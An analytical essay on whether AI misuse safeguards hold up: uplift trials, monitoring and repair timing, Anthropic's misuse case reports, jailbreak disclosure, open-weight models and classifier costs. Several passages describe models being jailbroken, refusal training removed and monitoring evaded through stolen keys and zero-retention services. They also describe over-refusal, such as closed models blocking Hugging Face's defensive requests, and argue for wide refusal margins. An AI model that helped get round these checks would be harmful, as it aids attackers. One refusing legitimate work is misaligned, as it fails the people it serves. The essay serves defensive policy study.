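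Other obstacles could remain. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not. Experts often count this tacit knowledge among the main barriers to biological weapons. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that relying on this barrier may create a false sense of security, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. Explosives differ from viruses, but the trial gives the argument some support, because more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

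The trial also left out parts of a weapons project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain the materials, and practised the steps separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. The trial included no skilled participants or teams, so it provides no estimate for the 20 people who mattered most in the invented example.

Developers' judgements on newer models are more worrying, though less rigorous. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's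 site, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with an undergraduate's knowledge could use the model to make such weapons.

Anthropic was more definite about the danger from capable attackers than about the danger from the novices its ASL-3 safeguards were built to stop. If Anthropic is right, a safety case limited to novices would leave out much of the risk from Mythos 5. But Anthropic based this judgement on tests of the model and expert opinion, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial that could check it.

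Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Its tests measure how well the models perform hacking tasks. Calculating the risk requires knowing how much more a particular person could achieve with a model than with existing tools, which the tests do not show.

### Who sets the threshold

Most developers have thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards, but far fewer have stated how much risk may remain once those safeguards are running. The Frontier Model Forum reports that companies mostly use capability thresholds because risk is much harder to estimate. Several frameworks refer to "significant" or "material" uplift without defining it, so each company decides for itself how much uplift is too much. The Forum suggests that the industry agree on a definition. That would make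 companies easier to compare, but the definition would still come from people who want to release the models.

Anthropic defended its 2025 decision not to set a numerical target partly by arguing that extremely restrictive measures could be out of proportion to their benefits and take resources from its other safety work. Since February 2026, its policy has called for Risk Reports that "quantify risk" across its models, but at least some of the ratings are still words rather than numbers. In August 2026, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reported.

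Clymer and colleagues want tolerable risk expressed as a number, but they leave it to the developer to produce that number by translating its own risk levels into expected harm. Their proposal also includes a useful test, which is that a highly capable model with safeguards should pose no more risk than a less capable model that the developer would release without them. Officials could apply this test without assigning a monetary value to lives. However, it assumes that the less capable model's risk was acceptable, which somebody also has to decide.

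The choice of baseline can change whether a release is acceptable, even when everyone agrees on how much risk is tolerable. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic counted the harm its models add to a world where attackers have only the kinds of tools available in 2023. Clymer and colleagues compare the release with a world in which the developer does not deploy the model, so their baseline could include other companies' models. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers both the absolute risk and the risk added to that from other developers' releases, according to thezvi. An authority should ask for both figures, because many releases could each add little enough risk to pass while the total kept rising.

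### Severity, uncertainty and benefits

A rare disaster can have the same expected harm as a series of small ones. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, the same as ten attacks a year that each kill 100. But a society might never recover from the larger attack. An authority could therefore limit the yearly chance of any attack above a certain size as well as the expected harm. Even the 0.2 extra successes a year in the original example would give about an 86% chance of at least one within ten years, which might be tolerable if a successful attack poisoned a few people but hardly if it started an epidemic.

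Uncertainty is a more serious difficulty, because the calculation multiplies several guesses. Suppose experts can say only that there are 100 to 10,000 novices, that the uplift is 0.1 to 1 percentage point, and that 1% to 20% of novices defeat the safeguards. The estimate then ranges from one extra success every 1,000 years to 20 every year. Choosing the cautious end of every range would protect the public but could block the release of nearly any model. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious estimates risk "crying wolf".

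A calculation this uncertain can still be useful. If a model's estimated risk stays below the threshold under every plausible set of inputs, an authority can approve the model with some confidence. If the estimate exceeds the threshold under all of them, the authority can easily refuse it. When the result depends on the inputs chosen, the developer should have to show which ones decide it. In the invented example, the most valuable next study would be of skilled attackers, even though nearly all the people in the example are novices.

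The risk calculation should also include some benefits. A model that helps companies find and fix security flaws may reduce the damage from cyber attacks, including attacks that use the model. Clymer and colleagues note that developers could count this as lowering the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage each attack does. The Frontier Model Forum also wants companies to weigh the benefits to defenders. Evidence of these benefits should meet the same standard as evidence of harm, because a model's ability to find flaws protects no one until somebody fixes them.

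Other benefits, such as faster programming or cheaper tutoring, do not reduce the risk of an attack, and weighing them against possible deaths is a political decision. The developer and its customers receive much of the gain, but an epidemic would also endanger people who have never used the model. That is a good reason for a public authority to choose the threshold and the attackers it covers, for independent testers to measure the safeguards, and for the developer to supply the rest of the calculation and let others challenge its assumptions.

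## Whether monitoring and repair can make up for a successful jailbreak

A broken safeguard may be tolerable if the developer notices the breach and closes it before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which requires rapid remediation, relies partly on this idea.

The developer loses time in three ways. It needs d days to detect that somebody has got past the safeguards, c days to confirm that the breach is real and how much it unlocks, and r days to repair it. Meanwhile the attacker needs e days to extract enough help from the model. Repair stops the attack if

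d + c + r < e

Once an attacker has the answers, repair protects people only from later attackers. Police or the intended victims may still be able to prevent the harm, because the attacker needs time to use the answers. But somebody has to warn them, and the developer has to know who the attacker is.

Public discussion concentrates on r, the easiest of the three to shorten. For example, the month that Clymer and colleagues allow for strengthening safeguards starts only once the developer knows that the risk is too high.

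### What a developer can do after release

Detection starts with the slower offline classifiers, which flag conversations for staff. The staff look for links between accounts and try to identify who is behind them. If they confirm misuse, they usually ban the accounts. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week.

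Bug bounties can also speed up detection and let the developer start retraining its classifiers before an attacker uses the jailbreak. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. AI Frontiers disputes this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. But a fast repair may cover only the reported technique, which was one of the doubts about the new classifier for Claude Fable 5.

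Such investigations depend on stored conversations. When Anthropic discovered in April 2026 that its biology classifiers had not been running on contractor traffic, it could review 11 months of transcripts. The Next Web reports that the company used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the contractors sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

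Anthropic could use the stored transcripts to check for damage, but they did not make up for the delay. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026. An attacker hired in May 2025 would have had most of a year to act.

### Self-assessment

In October 2026 Anthropic described self-assessment, a cheaper way of finding harmful conversations. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system prompts Claude to judge the safety of a conversation immediately after writing a response. Claude writes a short note, hidden from the user, that can give the reason for a flag, the type of harm, a priority level and whether Claude refused the request. The system has run since June on a large share of Claude's traffic and covers every Claude model released since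 Fable 5. It does not block anything.

On Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%.

The 78% measures agreement with the expensive classifier, which can also be wrong. Suppose 100 conversations are truly harmful and the expensive classifier finds 70 of them. Self-assessment would catch about 55 of those 70, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 85%, depending on how many of the other 30 it caught. Anthropic tested an earlier classifier for nuclear risks on artificial conversations with known labels. That classifier found almost 95% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. This test didn't depend on another classifier's accuracy, but artificial conversations may be easier to judge than real ones.

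A false-positive rate of 1% also produces far more false alarms than real cases when harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations will contain 100 harmful ones. Self-assessment would flag 78 of these and about 10,000 harmless ones, or about 128 false alarms for each real case. Staff cannot read all the flagged conversations promptly, so the developer has to use priority levels or a second classifier to choose among them. Self-assessment can therefore lengthen c, the time it takes to confirm a breach.

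An attacker who needs many conversations has more chances of being caught. If the system missed each harmful conversation independently 22% of the time, it would miss five in a row only about once in 1,900 cases. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because the model that the attacker has jailbroken also writes the assessment, and a technique that distorts its answer might distort the assessment too. Anthropic accepts that the system may miss harmful activity, especially when users try to evade its safeguards.

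### Misuse that Anthropic caught

Anthropic's reports on real misuse are a better test than benchmarks, although they can't include misuse the company failed to notice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. It also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

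A more serious case followed within weeks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, after sustained activity triggered an alert. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

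Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, it went from scanning a target to exploring the target's internal systems in one to four hours, while the human operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Extracting and sorting a database took another two to six hours. Ten days is quick for an investigation of this size, but the attackers could have stolen data from several organisations in that time. Anthropic also found evidence that they had passed their access to other teams, who could keep using it without Claude. The report gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took.

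Anthropic's September 2026 edition, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers many more operations. The second column of the table below gives what Anthropic has published about timing, which is often not much.

| Operation | Timing | What had happened by the time Anthropic stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage | Detected in mid-September 2025, then ten days of investigation | Attacks on roughly 30 organisations, with a handful of breaches and stolen data |
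| Extortion by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group | About three weeks of attacks using one stolen key to an AI service | Several large thefts, including more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | A month of attacks in spring 2026, all on stolen keys | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and theft of about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |
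| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | No dates published | A test launch of a guided rocket, which apparently failed |
| Grant application for research to enhance the chikungunya virus | Blocked by a classifier in May 2026, then investigated | No help from Claude with the blocked requests |
| French advertising agency running about 70 fake news sites | No detection date published | At least 8,913 articles, with little sign of real readers |

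The last two cases best support the claim that monitoring can make up for a breach. The biology classifier blocked the chikungunya requests, and the block led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The fake news network needed time to build an audience, and Anthropic removed it before it did.

Monitoring and repair are least effective in the cyber cases. The ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic's investigators would have had to detect, confirm and stop the attack in that time to prevent the breach.

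Banned users also came back quickly. The operator of the life sciences platform returned within days of the May bans, and within weeks was developing the platform further through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its results. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's reasoning, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time, and it can require suspicious users to verify their identity.

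The company also relied on outsiders for some leads. It found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from a group of investigators who track the mercenary company Wagner.

Only one of the 2026 cases, an instance of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. Strong safeguards may have kept attackers away from those models, or attackers may have used them without Anthropic noticing. The report does not contain enough evidence to tell which explanation is right, and most of the operations it describes used models with weaker safeguards.

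### A week of hacking and a single recipe

Even a late repair reduces the harm from a cyber campaign, because the attacker keeps needing the model. If a group breaches one organisation every three days and the developer stops it after three days instead of three weeks, there will be one victim instead of seven, though it may be too late to help the first.

A weapons project is different because the attacker may need the model only at the beginning. If the novice who needs 60 answers asks three questions a day, a developer that closes the jailbreak after ten days leaves this person with half the answers and perhaps no usable plan. But if the novice gets all 60 answers in one afternoon, closing the jailbreak the next morning is too late.

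In one of Anthropic's own cases, a user had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. It covered the hypothesis, experimental design, dosing and statistics. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus, and Anthropic's classifiers did not block it. A grant application is not a set of instructions for making a weapon, but an hour is far less than the weeks or months that Anthropic assumed in its design.

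Weapons projects leave more time after the extraction. If laboratory work takes six months and the developer notices the conversation after ten days, the authorities have more than five months to find the person. Here, good monitoring is much more useful than fast repair. But monitoring is of limited use if the account leads to the wrong person. Stolen keys make the activity appear to come from their legitimate owner, and the account behind the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

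An attacker can also keep using what they built with the model after they are banned. The engineers in Yemen had made simulation tools that run offline without Claude. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to develop a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant stopped further development with Claude but did not affect the system already in use.

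### Conversations the developer does not keep

To monitor its models, a developer must read what people tell them, or have software read it. ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement* points out that conversations with Claude are therefore not private from Anthropic, and that the company can change the model's output without telling the user. Anthropic says self-assessment collects no additional data, but the company may keep flagged conversations for investigation.

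The people under investigation may have done nothing wrong. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the scientists' names from its published biology cases because it did not claim that they intended harm and thought naming them could put them in danger. But it had examined their unpublished work, and in at least the chikungunya case it shared its findings with governments and other AI companies.

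Some business customers avoid much of this through zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their conversations. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want it. Classifiers can still block a request as it arrives, but the developer's investigators cannot read it later. Security Arsenal, a security company, notes that the customer's own logs are then the only record of what an attacker asked the model. If the contractor chats had been covered by zero data retention, Anthropic could not have reviewed them.

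The platform for life scientists used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking. After Anthropic banned the accounts it knew about, those users continued to reach Claude through companies with zero-retention arrangements. Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biology requires information about who the user is and at least basic data retention.

A developer could reserve its most hazardous capabilities for customers who let it retain their logs. It could also let customers keep encrypted logs themselves and open them only for an investigation, although that would be little use if the customer were the attacker. OpenAI's planned system of limited warnings might preserve more privacy, but OpenAI would still have to show that staff can confirm an attack from the warning alone.

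### Why researchers may not report a jailbreak

In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Gleave of FAR.AI describe how hard it can be to report a jailbreak to the developer. Both work in the field and would benefit from better reporting channels, but many of their examples concern published rules.

Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He used the address the company gives for such reports and received only an automatic reply.

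OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, but it is unclear whether a researcher who has signed one company's agreement may warn the others. A jailbreak could therefore remain usable on other companies' models after the first company has repaired its own.

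Researchers who test models outside bounty programs take a legal risk. Testing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage policies, and the promises of legal protection that cover ordinary security research may not apply to jailbreaks. Developers also worry that a record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence. Instead of reporting jailbreaks to the developer, some researchers publish them on social media, where attackers can read them before the developer has fixed the flaw, and others could sell them.

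Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes:

- limit NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts, let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and allow them to inform governments and other affected developers;
- publish the criteria for a severe jailbreak, ideally with appeals to an independent expert;
- accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm;
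- routinely share jailbreak data and fixes with one another, building on an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum has already arranged among its members.

These changes would shorten every delay, and the third and fourth look fairly cheap. The list omits the change that would most directly address the legal risk, a promise by developers not to ban or sue people who test in good faith and report privately. An attacker who got caught could claim to be a researcher, so the promise would need limits, such as requiring testers to register beforehand and report within a few days.

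In the longer term, the two want an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, and keep the details secret while the developers worked on a fix. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI models into the CERT Coordination Center's process, though developers do not have to respond to the reports.

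A clearinghouse that stores working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves. For biology jailbreaks, it might be safer to store only what each developer needs to reproduce the problem and to delete that information after the repair.

### Starting the clock at the right moment

The proposed clearinghouse would also publish how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks. These figures would be useful, but they depend on when the developer starts counting. Anthropic's promise of preliminary fixes for the most severe cyber jailbreaks takes effect once it has confirmed their severity, so a company could keep such a promise even if it took weeks to detect and confirm a jailbreak. Averages would also leave out jailbreaks that the developer never discovers. A company that fixed eight jailbreaks in two days each and missed two others would report an average of two days.

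Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) covers how companies prepare for emergencies. The possible answers include having tested, within the past year, the ability to return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and the ability to restrict particular capabilities quickly. Other possible answers are running live emergency drills and having a named incident commander with staff on duty around the clock. A company that can do these things can respond quickly in an emergency, but the response disrupts every customer.

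Detection is harder to test from outside, but an approving authority could run its own drills. Its testers would use an unreported jailbreak from ordinary accounts, on questions with safe substitutes for the dangerous answers. The authority would record how long the developer took to notice, how long it took to stop the accounts, and whether the testers could regain access the following week.

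## Whether one developer's safeguards matter while weaker models are available

A developer can spot a jailbreak within hours and ban everyone who used it, but it can't control which model those people try next. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists refused by one model could "shop around for another one". That would have been cheap in FAR.AI's tests, where two of the four leading models were jailbroken for under $300. If every attacker shops around, the public is protected only by the safeguards on the least protected model that is capable enough for the attack.

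Some users switch to another model when one refuses their request. @IT's Japanese trade article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the AI hosting company Hugging Face asked closed models for help defending itself during a cyber attack. Their safeguards blocked the requests, so it turned to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could also switch to an open-weight model.

However, an attacker may give up or get caught each time they switch models, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out. The substitute also has to be as good as the original. If only one model can do what the attacker needs, its safeguards still matter, even if other companies protect their models poorly.

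The invented example of 1,000 novices a year can put numbers on this. With no other model available, a new model's safeguards cut the extra successes from 4 a year to 0.2. Now add an unguarded model that raises a novice's chance of success by 0.3 percentage points, compared with the new model's 0.4. The 50 novices who break the new model's safeguards use the new model, and the other 950 use the unguarded one:

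50 × 0.004 + 950 × 0.003 = 3.05 extra successes a year

Without safeguards on the new model there would be 4 successes a year, so the safeguards now prevent 0.95 a year instead of 3.8. Once the unguarded model is as capable as the new one, they prevent none. Their value depends on how much more capable the guarded model is and how long it keeps that lead.

### How far behind the alternatives are

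The nearest alternative to a well-safeguarded model may be a closed model with poor safeguards. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. In its data to May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model, scored 151.6. The margins of error overlap, but someone who spent $278 jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro probably got a better model than Kimi K2.6. Google could fix that by adding stronger filters, but nobody can add filters to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones therefore limits what other developers' safeguards can achieve in the longer term.

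Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by four months on average between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. This method counts open models as having caught up even when they are probably still slightly behind. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher raises the estimate to six months. Epoch AI also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best closed models.

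The lag also changes from day to day. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because no better open model had appeared.

The main estimate for cyber attacks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which a model must carry out by itself, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. In 2025, AISI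 had measured a lag of six to ten months. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different measure, Epoch AI's cyber index, and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so it is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing.

All these figures measure how long ago closed models were as good as open ones are now, which may differ from how long open models will take to match today's best. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models lagged by four to seven months, they would match those two between August and November, but AISI declined to predict this. The Decoder reported that when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, whose weights were due for release in late July, it still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

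The closed models have also improved. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to complete a simulated attack that AISI had spent five months preparing. AISI ran the test without safeguards or human defenders.

The gap between open and closed models seems to depend on the kind of attack. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that in tests by the company Vals, a DeepSeek open model completed 73% of tasks on simulated corporate networks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's restricted cyber model. The report is second-hand, and the models were following multi-step instructions. If it is accurate, safeguards on the leading closed models protect more against the development of new exploits than against routine intrusions.

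### What defenders can do with the delay

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them too. This is a good argument for giving defenders vetted access early, but it assumes that the closed models' safeguards hold in the meantime and that organisations install the fixes. The notes to Cognitive Revolution's interview with Gleave mention hospitals that take more than a year to install fixes, so a delay of four to seven months is too short for them.

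Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Claude run, although DeepSeek makes less progress in each run.

### Why these figures do not apply to biology

AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. Epoch AI's general score covers many subjects, so a model's score could rise because it improved at mathematics or programming while its virology stayed the same. Developers can also remove hazardous biology specifically, as OpenAI says it did for its open-weight model. An open model that is four months behind overall could be much further behind in biology, or not behind at all.

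Any lag in open models' test scores may also be a poor guide to the danger they pose. AISI had already reported that models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Yet in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with leading models did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than those without. @IT records the objection that building a biological weapon involves far greater practical obstacles than attacking software. If practical skill and materials are the main obstacles, an open model that catches up on tests may add little danger. But if good advice can overcome those obstacles, an open model that gives enough of it may already exist, and trailing the best closed model would not make it safe.

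Attackers have fewer easy substitutes among closed models in biology than in other hazardous fields. Gleave notes that Gemini and Grok were much more robust on biology questions than on chemical, nuclear or explosives questions, partly because developers had started with biology. An attacker refused by one closed model would therefore have more reason to try an open-weight one.

### Safeguards on weights that anyone can change

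Classifiers run on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The developer also can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. Refusal training stays in the weights, but AISI says people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks in AISI's testing, but AISI got past those refusals with little effort. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations in the joint test. Gleave says FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to get past a model's safeguards.

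A model's large size gives some protection. According to @IT, Kimi K3 is too large to run realistically on a user's own machine, so most people will use it through a hosting company, which could add classifiers and keep logs. But a well-funded attacker could rent the hardware and run a private copy.

Researchers are working on safeguards that would survive such changes. Besides data filtering and removable modules, Gleave is hopeful about tamper-resistant training, which aims to make refusals hard to train away. Filtering has the best evidence so far, though someone with the right data may be able to undo it cheaply. Nobody seems to have shown that refusals in a frontier-sized open model can survive a determined attempt to remove them. FAR.AI is offering $2 million in grants for work on open-weight safety, but such safeguards are still a research goal, and an approving authority could not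 yet rely on them.

### Judging each model by the risk it adds

An authority could approve a model if it adds little to the risk from models that are already available:

added risk = risk with this model − risk without it

In the invented example, the new model adds 1 success a year if released without safeguards and 0.05 with them. Once the freely available model catches up, even a release without safeguards adds nothing and would pass. This is somewhat reasonable, because blocking the new model's answers would then inconvenience honest users and stop almost no one else.

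But models that are dangerous together can also pass the test. Suppose two companies sell equally capable closed models without safeguards, and no other model is nearly as capable. Withdrawing just one would change nothing, because attackers would use the other, so each company can show that its own model adds no risk and pass. Yet the two models together account for all four extra successes, and safeguards on both could prevent most of the harm.

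Requiring the same minimum safeguards for every model above a set level of capability would remove this excuse. But open-weight models cannot meet a requirement for working classifiers, so a strict rule would in effect ban their release above that level. Businesses have resisted much milder measures. @IT reports that 235 companies, eventually including Google and OpenAI, signed a letter against restricting open models after the White House hinted in July 2026 that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models.

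A national ban would also miss many open-weight models, since most of the leading ones come from China and anyone can copy them. Gleave expects that if all American developers adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models. He thinks the United States and China could plausibly enforce common safety standards by making them a condition of access to each other's markets.

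An authority can combine the two approaches by separating the alternatives it can change from those it cannot. It should count weights that are already public as part of the existing risk, because nobody can recall them, but it should not count a rival's closed model, because it can require the rival to protect it. Under this rule, the two companies in the example could no longer use each other as an excuse. Each open-weight release would still weaken the case for safeguards on closed models, so the authority would need to assess open models before publication, including what people could do with them after removing their refusals.

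### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a definition of a common minimum, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0. It covers cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The standard lists common jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them, and requires that "no known or readily discoverable instance" of them reliably gets usable help from the model.

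FAR.AI based this minimum standard on defences that some developers already use and have described publicly, such as monitoring the model's hidden reasoning and filtering questions and answers separately. It suggests that governments could require the standard in public contracts, use it to decide which models need the most testing, and refer to it in international negotiations.

A model that fails FAR.AI's tests is open to attacks that its competitors already stop, so failure is a good reason to refuse approval. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model's safeguards work, since GPT-5.5 did well in the tests even though AISI jailbroke it in six hours.

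FAR.AI says developers can meet the standard just by adopting known defences, but it also says the best safeguards resulted from more than a year of work. An authority that introduced the standard would therefore have to give companies time to comply or restrict their models until they did.

The main objection is that a list of known attacks soon goes out of date. Version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks, so it was already behind the best methods when it appeared. Developers could also train their models against only the listed techniques. FAR.AI deliberately left the harder attacks for later versions, plans regular revisions and has kept some attacks private. The listed techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a developer would find it hard to pass by blocking particular prompts.

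Even an old list has some use, because a novice who copies a jailbreak from a forum will probably use an old technique. But an authority would need to retest approved models whenever the standard changed, and keep part of each test secret.

Version 1.0 also leaves out open-weight models while FAR.AI works out a fair standard for them, so it does not yet cover the models Gleave expects misuse to move to. It does not require stronger protection for more capable models either. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreement on how biological safeguards should strengthen as capabilities grow. Until there is agreement, an authority could use the Minimal Standard to reject poorly protected models and require long tests, by experts who adapt their methods, for any closed model that can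 do more than the best open one.

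## What the safeguards cost in refused science and computing

The easiest way for a developer to do well in long expert tests is to block more requests, including many from people with good reasons to ask. For example, closed models refused to help Hugging Face during a cyber attack. How often safeguards block legitimate requests depends largely on the classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks an exchange.

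Suppose a classifier screens a million exchanges, 100 of which are harmful. With a high threshold, it blocks 80 of the harmful exchanges and 500 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold raises those numbers to 95 and 5,000. The classifier then blocks 15 more harmful exchanges and 4,500 more harmless ones, or 300 wrong refusals for each additional harmful exchange blocked.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on what a harmful answer could do. If p is the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm that blocking a harmful request prevents, and C the cost of blocking a legitimate one, then blocking is worthwhile when

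p × H > (1 − p) × C

If a harmful answer would do 10,000 times as much damage as a wrong refusal, the developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests it blocked near that threshold would be harmless. Anthropic's choice of a wide safety margin for Claude Fable 5 follows this reasoning.

### From 24% more computing to about 1%

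The first prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the prototype's successor raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%, compared with the same model without classifiers. The 2026 system flags 0.05% of traffic and, according to Anthropic, would increase Claude Opus 4's computing use by roughly 1%.

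Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The first is the percentage-point increase in the refusal rate when classifiers were added, measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase amounted to about 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. The second is the share of all exchanges that the classifiers flagged as harmful during a month-long trial on live traffic. A flag does not raise the refusal rate if the model would have refused the request anyway.

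Cunningham and colleagues also give refusal rates on production traffic for all four of the designs they tested, which is a fairer comparison:

| Design | Computing, relative to the first design | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

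By this measure, refusals fell by about a third between the first design and the last, though the last refuses slightly more than the two before it. These rates are partly chosen, since the researchers set the earlier designs' classifier thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

The fall in computing is much larger, and simple arithmetic explains most of the last step. Let the cost of running the full classifier on one exchange be 1. In the two-stage cascade, a smaller classifier that costs about a third as much reads everything, and the full one reads about 10% of exchanges:

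1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of that cost. In the final system, the linear probe replaces it at almost no cost and passes on only 5.5% of exchanges:

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This takes about an eighth of the computation, which matches the saving the researchers report. In one illustration, they calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

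The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in computing compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which used the most computing of the four designs. Compared with the first design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Some of the reduction came from a newer classifier and more efficient software, which would have lowered the computing needed for any of the designs.

The 1% estimate covers only classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Fable 5 has others, including one for cyber security, and each presumably requires some additional computing. Even so, a large developer can no longer easily argue that good classifiers take too much computing.

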